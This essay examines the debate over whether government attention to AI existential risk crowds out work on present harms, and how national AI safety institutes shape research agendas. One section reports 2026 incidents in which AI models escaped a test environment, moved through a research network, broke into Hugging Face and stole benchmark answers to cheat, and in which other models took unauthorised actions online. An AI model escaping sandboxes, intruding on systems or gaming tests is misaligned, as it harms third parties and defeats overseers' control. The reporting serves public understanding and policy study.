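# Existential risk, present harms and the spread of national AI safety research

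## The two kinds of AI risk and the governments that study them

Governments study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) to decide what to test, fund and regulate. None has the money, staff or legislative time to study every danger at once, so each has to choose where to begin. A ministry with fifty AI specialists, for example, has to decide how many should study whether a chatbot would help someone build a biological weapon, and how many should study whether software that sorts job applications treats women worse than men.

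Since 2023, much of the debate over AI policy has been about whether governments should focus on existential risk or present harms. Critics of the focus on existential risk say it neglects people AI is already harming. Others answer that concern about both can grow together, and that a leading country's research on the most serious dangers can draw other countries into that research.

Uneven evidence makes the choice harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the science and grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. It found robust evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future systems. The report calls this an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof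 may leave people exposed.

### Existential risk and present harms

An existential risk from AI is a risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term into use in the early 2000s. Its second half covers outcomes in which people survive but can never recover, such as a worldwide dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. The route to such outcomes that researchers discuss most is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

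Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), surveillance and lost jobs. In *AI safety*, a briefing for members of the British Parliament, Rough (2026) gives the example of a diagnostic tool that works less well for patients from ethnic minorities, which can happen when the training data underrepresent them. There are also many cases of scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, though Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

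The cases show that the two kinds of AI risk cannot be separated by when the harm occurs or by how large it is.

The danger that AI will help someone make a biological weapon lies mostly in the future, but companies have already had to act on it. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Classifying a risk also requires more than knowing how many people it could kill. An engineered outbreak that killed ten million people would be one of the worst disasters in history, but humanity would recover from it. The outbreak would be existential only if it killed everyone or permanently wrecked civilisation.

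Mass unemployment caused by AI would also be a very large harm, and most of it has not happened. In evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. If AI displaced half of all office workers, the damage would far exceed that of most present harms, but it would not be existential, because a society can retrain people, support them and rebuild.

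AI-aided cyberattacks are already happening and may become much bigger. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. According to Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, government testers found that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

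The terms "existential risk" and "present harms" therefore leave out many dangers that are grave but survivable and mostly still to come, and much government work on AI addresses these. A critic may count a test of whether a model helps with pathogens as spending on existential risk, while a health minister may count it as ordinary preparation for epidemics. Any tally of what a government neglects depends on how the person counting labels such work.

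People who doubt that AI will end humanity can still worry a great deal about this middle band of risks. Interviewed by Ahmed (2026) for *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*, Narayan first raised today's cybersecurity risks, then biochemical risk and models that go beyond what people have asked of them. He called the further steps needed to make any of these risks existential "quite significant and severe". In the column *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, technology journalist Franzen (2026) rejects the extinction scenario more firmly and sees people using AI to hurt others as a much more likely danger.

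### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and does or funds safety research, usually without power to regulate. Safety research is work to measure, understand and reduce the dangers of AI systems, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain announced its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies three functions that the British, American and Japanese institutes shared: research, the development of standards, and cooperation with companies and other governments. All three involve evaluations, in which staff set a model a series of tasks and record what it can do. The UK institute's early evaluations covered help with cyberattacks, expert-level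 knowledge of chemistry and biology, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions unaided, and how easily users could get round a model's safeguards. Such an institute cannot fine a company or block a release, so it negotiates for access to models. Araujo and colleagues think the prospect of tougher law has probably helped it gain that access. The European Union's AI Office does similar technical work but also regulates.

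### Two questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about existential risk and present harms often conflate two questions. The first is whether, within a government, attention to one AI risk takes attention, money or authority away from another, which is called crowding out. The second is whether research in one country changes what other countries do. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice changes the chance that others make the same choice.

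Whether concern about existential risk crowds out work on present harms is a separate question from whether a country's safety research spreads abroad. A government might let discrimination cases pile up because its ministers think only about extinction, and its research might still have no influence on other countries. Another might fund both kinds of work properly and find that a dozen countries copy its tests. The two questions also require different evidence. To detect crowding out, researchers have to examine budgets, mandates and staff time within a country and estimate what present harms would have received without the concern about existential risk. Evidence of diffusion depends on an estimate of what other countries would have done anyway, given that they read the same news and deal with the same companies.

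The spread of national AI safety research affects which risks get studied, because a country that adopts another's research agenda also adopts its gaps. Japan's institute shows how this could happen. Araujo and colleagues report that, as of 2024, it planned to do no research and development of its own and to draw on evaluations by other institutes. If its partners have built tests for hacking and pathogens but none for discrimination, an institute in that position can't test for discrimination unless someone in its own country writes a test.

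Whether such a gap matters depends on whether other bodies fill it. Araujo and colleagues defend a narrow mandate, arguing that sector departments are better at handling most AI problems in their own areas, while frontier models change so fast that they need a dedicated body. They also report the criticism that institutes specialise too much and may neglect fairness and bias. In Britain, other parts of government act on present harms. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, took credit for a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, a measure separate from the UK institute's testing. A country can copy the institute without adopting the ban, and where other regulators are weak, the same narrow agenda leaves a larger gap than it does in Britain.

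The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations advised on it, and staff of the UK institute served in its secretariat, so its choice of subjects reaches many officials. Bengio and colleagues justify the cut by pointing to bodies with a broader remit, including a United Nations scientific panel on AI. That panel's preliminary report, as UN News (2026) describes it, covers the economy, the environment, human rights, democracy and child safety. A government would need to read both documents to learn about most of the risks, because taking its priorities from the safety report alone would repeat that report's omissions.

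### The first surge: 2023

For a long time, the idea that AI might destroy humanity was discussed mainly by philosophers and a few computer scientists. It reached heads of government in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

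In November the British government brought ministers, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. China, the United States and the European Union signed its declaration. The passage on frontier AI that Araujo and colleagues quote is more concrete than the spring's warnings. In it, the signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also named disinformation. They acknowledged wider concerns about human rights, fairness and privacy too, though critics objected that these got too little of the summit's agenda.

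The warnings of 2023 were forecasts, and there was little way to test them on the AI systems of the time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later wrote that a pause had made little sense then because the models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the dangers on such models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

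### The second surge: 2026

The second surge came in the second half of 2026 and began with documented incidents. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skill on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with their usual refusals reduced. The test environment had no direct internet connection and could only fetch software packages through an intermediary server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to get out, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then entered Hugging Face's systems, in one case using stolen credentials and further unknown flaws, and took the benchmark's solutions from its production database to cheat on the test. Hugging Face reconstructed more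 than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Other disclosures followed. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that a misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. On 4 August the UK institute reported an incident of its own, in which a Claude model that its testers had deliberately connected to the internet took a series of unauthorised actions there. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found a fourth case by September.

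People disagree about how much these incidents reveal about existential risk. They were present harms, because computer programs broke into other people's computers. Narayan told Parliament that all of them arose in testing or development, and that some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to treat this as true. He said that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, but that a significant risk to public safety could arise if capabilities outran the means of control.

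In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel accepted that basic security practices had failed at OpenAI, but said it was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. His report had concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk.

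Part of that shift comes from new evidence, since the February report covered only the period up to December 2025, and part may come from a broader definition. The United Nations panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to count on steering, restraining or halting an AI system that acts on its own. It omits the February report's condition that there be no clear way to regain control, so a brief, local episode far short of extinction could qualify. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

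On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, a personal estimate that none of the summer's incidents could confirm or refute.

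On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, he argued, and development might outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He also warned that a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage, and he feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each frontier company; common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries; and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that leaders of other large AI companies joined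 the call.

Legislators and ministers responded within weeks. US Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. A House of Commons committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October, and the next day UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced that the committee had opened a long-term inquiry. The British government had already said it would explore changes to a cybersecurity bill and related rules to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from emerging AI risks. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said those risks include autonomous AI systems evading human oversight.

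## The case that a focus on existential risk crowds out present harms

The argument that a focus on existential risk crowds out present harms appeared within days of the first warnings of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause had cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors. Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* that the four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as ways to tell real media from synthetic, but said its hype "steers the discourse" towards imagined digital minds. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

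When Hinton left Google that May, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company that his alarm distracted from more pressing threats. In June she called the talk of extinction a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, complained the same month that a "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from problems they could already work on. A *Nature* editorial urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and Price and Connelly (2023) quoted it in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*.

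Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist whose research exposed racial and gender gaps in face-analysis software, wrote in her book *Unmasking AI* (2023) that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The passage also appears in AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*. She did not object to preventing deadly AI, and she pointed governments to the campaign to ban autonomous weapons.

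The fullest version of this argument comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay they wrote soon after the extinction statement of May 2023. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. If extinction is made a global priority, they say, some of the lawmaking, research and funding it receives will be diverted from work on surveillance, cybersecurity, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They think extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely and object to ranking it alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't want research on it to stop.

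They also claim that putting extinction first may weaken work on known harms, but that putting known harms first does not weaken work against extinction. Scarcity alone can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on loss of control. The claim depends on present work also being useful later. People who learn to recognise manipulation by AI, for instance, are better protected against both today's scammers and a future system that tries to talk someone into deploying a weapon, whereas a rule written for superintelligence may do nothing for victims of fraud. This argument applies less well to an AI agent that hides its actions from its testers, because an anti-fraud campaign wouldn't detect it.

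People still make this argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that Whittaker and the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff pressed it throughout 2025, mainly because they worried that stories of an AI takeover hide the concentration of economic and computing power. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, make their case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the American research institution Brookings, put urgent harms first, partly because researchers had fewer resources. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Brookings asked its experts whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats, in *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

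### Attention

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed a theory of why the rise of one problem might mean the fall of another. They described newspapers, parliaments, courts and foundations as arenas with a limited carrying capacity. A newspaper has limited pages and a committee has limited days for hearings, but the number of situations that people could call problems is practically endless. Problems therefore compete for space, and drama and novelty help them win it. Success in one arena also spreads to others, since legislators read the news and journalists report on hearings. On this theory, human extinction should compete very well for attention against a problem such as a faulty algorithm for housing benefit.

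In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Jian-Hua Zhu (1992) proposed a stricter version in which the public agenda is zero-sum, so one issue gains attention only when others lose it. He found support for this in American news coverage and polls on the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit.

If the theory applies to AI, coverage of bias and surveillance should drop below its expected level whenever extinction is in the news, and recover as the alarm fades. But a zero-sum agenda only means that some issue loses attention, and that issue could be tax policy or a foreign war. The critics' argument requires that present AI harms lose attention. This is most likely where AI gets a fixed amount of space, such as one technology correspondent at a newspaper or one AI bill in a parliamentary session. Where AI can take space from other subjects, both kinds of AI risk may gain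 attention. Survey experiments have since tested the same question on individual readers.

### Research money

Loi and colleagues support their claim about resources with examples. OpenAI has offered grants for research on controlling superhuman AI since 2023. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, directed $336 million to AI safety research. The UK institute's Alignment Project, backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, funds research on keeping AI systems aligned with people's goals.

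These examples show that a lot of money goes to such research, but not that funders diverted it from work on present harms. If crowding out occurs, a funder with a fixed AI budget will turn down more proposals on discrimination or privacy as its spending on alignment rises. A donor who funds alignment instead of buying malaria nets doesn't reduce the money available for research on bias.

Loi and colleagues also expect existential risk to crowd out present harms because of how some donors compare causes. These donors use expected value, which multiplies how good or bad an outcome is by its probability. Suppose one policy would certainly save ten million people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of averting an extinction that would prevent a quadrillion future lives. The second policy has an expected value of a billion lives, a hundred times that of the first, and a larger guess about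 the future population would widen the gap. Loi and colleagues accept that work on present and future harms could in theory inform each other, but they think this stops happening once funders reason this way, because no present harm can ever score high enough. They add that the probabilities are personal guesses about events without precedent, and that the calculation leaves out human rights.

The objection works against people who rely on tiny probabilities and enormous future populations, but not against those who think the danger is near. Hubinger's personal estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade, multiplied by the eight billion people now alive, comes to over 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Critics who object to the arithmetic still have to explain why such an estimate is too high.

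Published research gives a rough idea of where the effort has gone. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort, by title and abstract, 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They defined "safety" as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and "ethics" as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent), while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213.

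Safety therefore overtook ethics, but the share of ethics papers still rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent while the conferences nearly tripled in size. That growth is hard to reconcile with simple displacement. Ethics might have grown even faster if safety had not attracted so many students and grants, but a count of papers can't show whether it would have.

### Legislative time

If debating frontier AI takes legislators' time away from present harms, bills on discrimination, privacy or labour would get fewer hearings, or lose clauses, in sessions when frontier AI is on the agenda. Comparing those sessions with earlier ones would be a reasonable first test, although bills stall for many other reasons.

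Richards and colleagues also describe how one rule might obstruct another. A government that feared an uncontrollable AI might restrict the open release of models and their training data. This could make it harder to see how AI systems work, and harder for small companies to compete with large ones. In that case, a law against existential risk would set back work on present harms even if parliament had time for both. Counting hearings would not reveal this damage, so anyone looking for it would have to read what the laws require.

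President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is early evidence against this crowding out. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, and it also addressed algorithmic discrimination. Buolamwini told WFDD, a public radio station, that it was "very encouraging" to see such protections in the order. However, an executive order takes up no time in Congress, so it is weak evidence about legislation.

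### Experts and the meaning of "safety"

A narrow definition of AI safety could push present harms aside even if nobody cut funding for work on them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare several definitions of the field and favour one on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes work on both biased lending software and rogue agents. They contrast it with the "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. They argue that many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked, but act on the narrow one.

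Under the narrow definition, researchers have to justify other work as a means of preventing catastrophe. Two teams might run the same experiment on stopping a chatbot from producing hate speech. One team presents it as help for the people whom hate speech hurts. The other adds the premise that what works on this chatbot will also work on far more powerful systems, and only this second team counts as having done safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the premise has nothing to do with the quality of the experiment. The researchers who think to add it will mostly be those who already accept the narrow definition, so the definition selects for people who agree with it.

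The boundary also affects whom governments consult. If a minister asks for safety experts and the field consists of people who study catastrophe, specialists in discrimination won't be invited. This should be visible in witness lists, advisory boards and the backgrounds of institutes' staff. The people consulted could differ a good deal from AI researchers in general. In a survey that Responsible AI UK describes, only 3 percent of researchers said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, against 11 percent for malicious use and 7 percent for jobs. But the question was only about their greatest worry, so someone who chose malicious use may still take loss of control very seriously.

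A narrow definition of safety in an institute's mandate determines which tests it builds and can leave out discrimination, as critics feared when Britain removed bias from its institute's remit. Company policies already follow this pattern. Silva and Oduro note that AI developers' frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for a model that works worse for Black users in housing or employment. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions, with frameworks that cover discrimination.

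The conference papers show a similar divide. About 11 percent of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts, and none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. Silva and Oduro's definitions put most work on social bias under ethics, which explains part of the gap. The wording of the abstracts is a check that does not depend on those definitions, and only three of the 254 papers that focus on race described the racial harm in the language of safety. Several papers found that a safety measure itself, such as a filter for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English, but their authors still presented the finding as ethics.

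The same data are evidence against the idea that catastrophic risk dominates the field. Only 28 of the safety papers, 1.3 percent, were mainly about deceptive models, methods of controlling AI, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, and training models to behave as intended. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn against a second narrow definition, which treats safety as a branch of engineering, and that definition fits these papers better. Present harms may be missing from these papers because the researchers measure models and seldom study the people who use them.

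Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the objection that a broader definition would take effort away from preventing catastrophe. They reply that work on preventing catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it reduced more harm, though they suspect that it often would not. Their proposal requires funders to compare a small chance of disaster with a certain but limited injustice, and people on the two sides of this debate disagree about that comparison.

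### The harms that governance agendas leave out

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024) tried to list the harms that a focus on catastrophe leaves out. Foundation models are general-purpose systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers build other products on. The team, most of them at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, thought the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI had concentrated on technical safety and speculative disasters, although researchers had already documented many other harms.

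They began with a core set of papers that team members suggested, then followed references and citations to collect 64 works. A search of five academic databases produced 114 papers, 11 of which they already had, for a total of 167. Three researchers grouped keywords from the abstracts into categories, which the whole team refined into 14 categories of risk and harm. The team mapped these onto three levels: individual (such as psychological or financial damage), social, and "biospheric" (effects on the natural environment). Bias and discrimination accounted for a large part of the literature. Few papers focused on people becoming too dependent on AI systems.

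The study is good evidence that researchers had described a wide range of harms by 2023. It is much weaker evidence that governments ignored them, because the team did not sort the summit or G7 documents into the same 14 categories. The Bletchley declaration did mention human rights, fairness and privacy. A proper test would apply the categories to what governments wrote and to what they funded, since a harm can appear in a declaration and receive no funding. The review also covered only academic work in English, and many of the papers had not been peer reviewed.

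### The advantage to companies

Some critics think that companies gain when governments judge them on future dangers. Loi and colleagues argue that profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it does not. A company can therefore fund research on superintelligence and look responsible without changing anything it sells today. An opinion article in Scientific American accuses corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this danger "safety-washing". If these critics are right, we would expect companies to welcome duties on future systems and fight rules on copyright, discrimination or working conditions that would cost them money now.

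But people in the industry have made the crowding-out argument too. In the autumn of 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculation about the future crowd out nearer problems. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, called doomsday scenarios a distraction from immediate risks such as misinformation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, co-wrote the essay by Richards and colleagues.

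That makes it hard to argue that extinction talk serves the industry as a whole, because companies have different interests. Meta was giving away its models and had reason to fear limits on open release, while a market leader might welcome expensive safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Rules about catastrophe also impose costs on companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harms from the largest models. The slowdown that Amodei and other company leaders called for in September 2026 would delay their own companies' products, though common limits would also hold back their competitors.

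Speakers' motives are poor evidence of whether crowding out happens. One company can use fear of extinction to avoid rules on present harms, while another can use present harms to avoid rules on frontier models. Lobbying records would be better evidence than executives' speeches because they show which bills each company supported and opposed.

### The version from poorer countries

In international politics, critics complain that rich countries' fears set the agenda for everyone. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that people's idea of the worst case depends on their culture, including its idea of intelligence. They expect that, without a forum in which all countries have a say, the rules will suit rich countries and large companies, and the rest of the world will have to accept them. They also fear "hermeneutical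 injustice", the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for the wrong done to people whose experience others cannot understand because shared concepts leave it out. For example, a chatbot that imposes foreign expectations on women might harm a community, yet no international list of AI risks might have a category for that harm.

Their complaint is broader than the crowding-out argument because they object to imported rules in general. A European law on fundamental rights could suit an African country as badly as an American test for biological weapons. Applied to existential risk, the argument implies that poorer countries will copy rich countries' priorities, and that their strategies will increasingly cover frontier dangers but give little space to local harms.

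Evidence from Africa does not fit that prediction well. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined African governments' AI policies and public statements and found that their engagement with safety was uneven and concentrated on immediate risks. Morocco stressed the dangers of advanced AI most, while Ghana was enthusiastic about AI and gave development more weight than safety. Some African researchers want to pursue AI safety on their own terms, as the title of *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) indicates.

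The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) finds that governments neglect the harms people suffer from surveillance, discrimination and intimidation, while safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of policy. However, the growth it describes is mostly in technical safeguards, such as making systems reliable and hard to attack, which governments may want whether or not they worry about extinction. One exception it cites is the Gambia, whose policy on protecting children and vulnerable groups online places duties on service providers and the police.

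Rich countries' priorities may have more influence at international meetings than in national strategies. A small ministry that sends its only AI specialist to a summit on frontier models loses time that the specialist could have spent on domestic problems, even if its own strategy never mentions extinction.

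## The case that the two concerns can be pursued together

Some people who reject the crowding-out argument say there is no good evidence that talk of existential risk has taken anything away from work on present harms. Others say the two concerns are complements, meaning that more work on one raises the value or the supply of work on the other.

### The "Distraction Argument"

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt criticisms from editorials, blogs and interviews as a formal argument, which they call the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, on investment, policy debate, companies and political leaders. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. They do not attribute the whole argument to any one critic.

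For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment in AI | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. | No evidence. ChatGPT more likely attracted the money, and the worry followed. | Not shown. Investment could support work on both kinds of risk. |
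| Technology executives dominate policy debate and call for self-regulation | Partly. Executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists. | Probably not. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debate too, usually by playing risks down. | Calls for self-regulation could, but companies make them anyway, and fear of extinction strengthens the case for regulation. |
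| AI companies steer discussion towards future risks | Little evidence. Google's chief executive called biased output from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. | Probably not. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of a different tactic, using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. | Somewhat, if companies talk only about systems that do not exist and play down current harms. |
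| Political leaders write laws about future AI | Doubtful. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes, and President Biden's 2023 order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. | No. Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. | In principle, if rules took effect only once AI reached some future capability. |

They also reject the second premise, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They rely on data from the researcher Erich Grunewald, which suggest that interest in present harms held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. They conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported".

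Several of their examples are too weak to support that conclusion. Google's apology shows that a company reacts when its product embarrasses it, but not what its lobbyists tell legislators. OpenAI could have silenced its staff about safety problems while talking publicly about superintelligence, so the whistleblowers' complaint does not rule out the tactic critics describe. Newsom's veto shows that one governor resisted a bill on catastrophic risk, but California's legislators had already spent time passing it. The deepfake laws are better evidence. They passed in the same year, which shows that debate about catastrophe did not stop work on present harms, although other such bills may still have failed for lack of time.

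The reconstruction also leaves out the simplest version of the critics' case, the argument from scarcity that Richards and colleagues made. Someone could reject all four effects in the table and still accept this argument. Swoboda and colleagues discuss scarcity only briefly, under the second premise, where they concede that talk of existential risk could lead to "some" distraction. Their example is cleaning bias and toxic language out of training data, which a person worried about present harms might put first and a person worried about extinction might think useless. Since they accept that such trade-offs exist, the remaining disagreement is about how large they are, and a handful of examples from 2023 and 2024 can't settle that.

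One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause and has a stake in the conclusion. This is a reason to look for examples the team did not choose, though not to reject the reasoning, which anyone can check.

### How unlikely a disaster has to be before it can be ignored

Even if the two concerns do compete, a government has to decide which dangers are too improbable to bother with. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes an example from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out to be well, because missing a real heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting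 an innocent person is such a serious wrong. In both cases the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide to how safe AI should be. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He argues that a technology that could kill everyone should be at least that safe. The comparison is loose, since airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year and can learn from each crash, while people might build an uncontrollable AI only once. But even under a much less demanding standard, the risk estimated by researchers such as Hubinger would be far higher than people should accept.

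Price's rule, like the expected-value reasoning that Loi and colleagues criticised, could let a person block almost any activity by imagining a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

His argument works well against *Nature*'s editors, who had dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering, but it does not show that attention to existential risk takes nothing away from other problems. An emergency room that admits everyone with chest pain has fewer beds for other patients. Price grants that time and money are limited, and thinks this favours studying short-term and long-term risks together, to avoid inefficient specialisation. He does not estimate how much a joint approach would save.

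### How present harms could contribute to a catastrophe

If present harms make an existential catastrophe more likely, reducing them also reduces existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe several ways this could happen. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor", which means a condition that might not destroy humanity by itself but makes a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one.

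Social media platforms, for example, use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, and false or angry posts often do. During the Covid-19 pandemic, conspiracy theories about vaccines spread this way. If the same thing happened in a much deadlier pandemic, fewer people would protect themselves and more would die. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also argued that AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, and that an AI arms race could lead developers to skip safety checks and make nuclear war more likely. Rivalry between states seemed especially important to them because it could worsen five of the six sources of existential risk they considered. They did not quantify these effects and called such comparisons highly uncertain.

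Their account includes some present harms, such as disinformation and surveillance, but not others, such as biased hiring software. Recent work on how AI worsens older dangers covers a similar range. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes an 18-month project, run with the Future of Life Institute, that covered nuclear weapons, biology, cybersecurity and military uses of AI.

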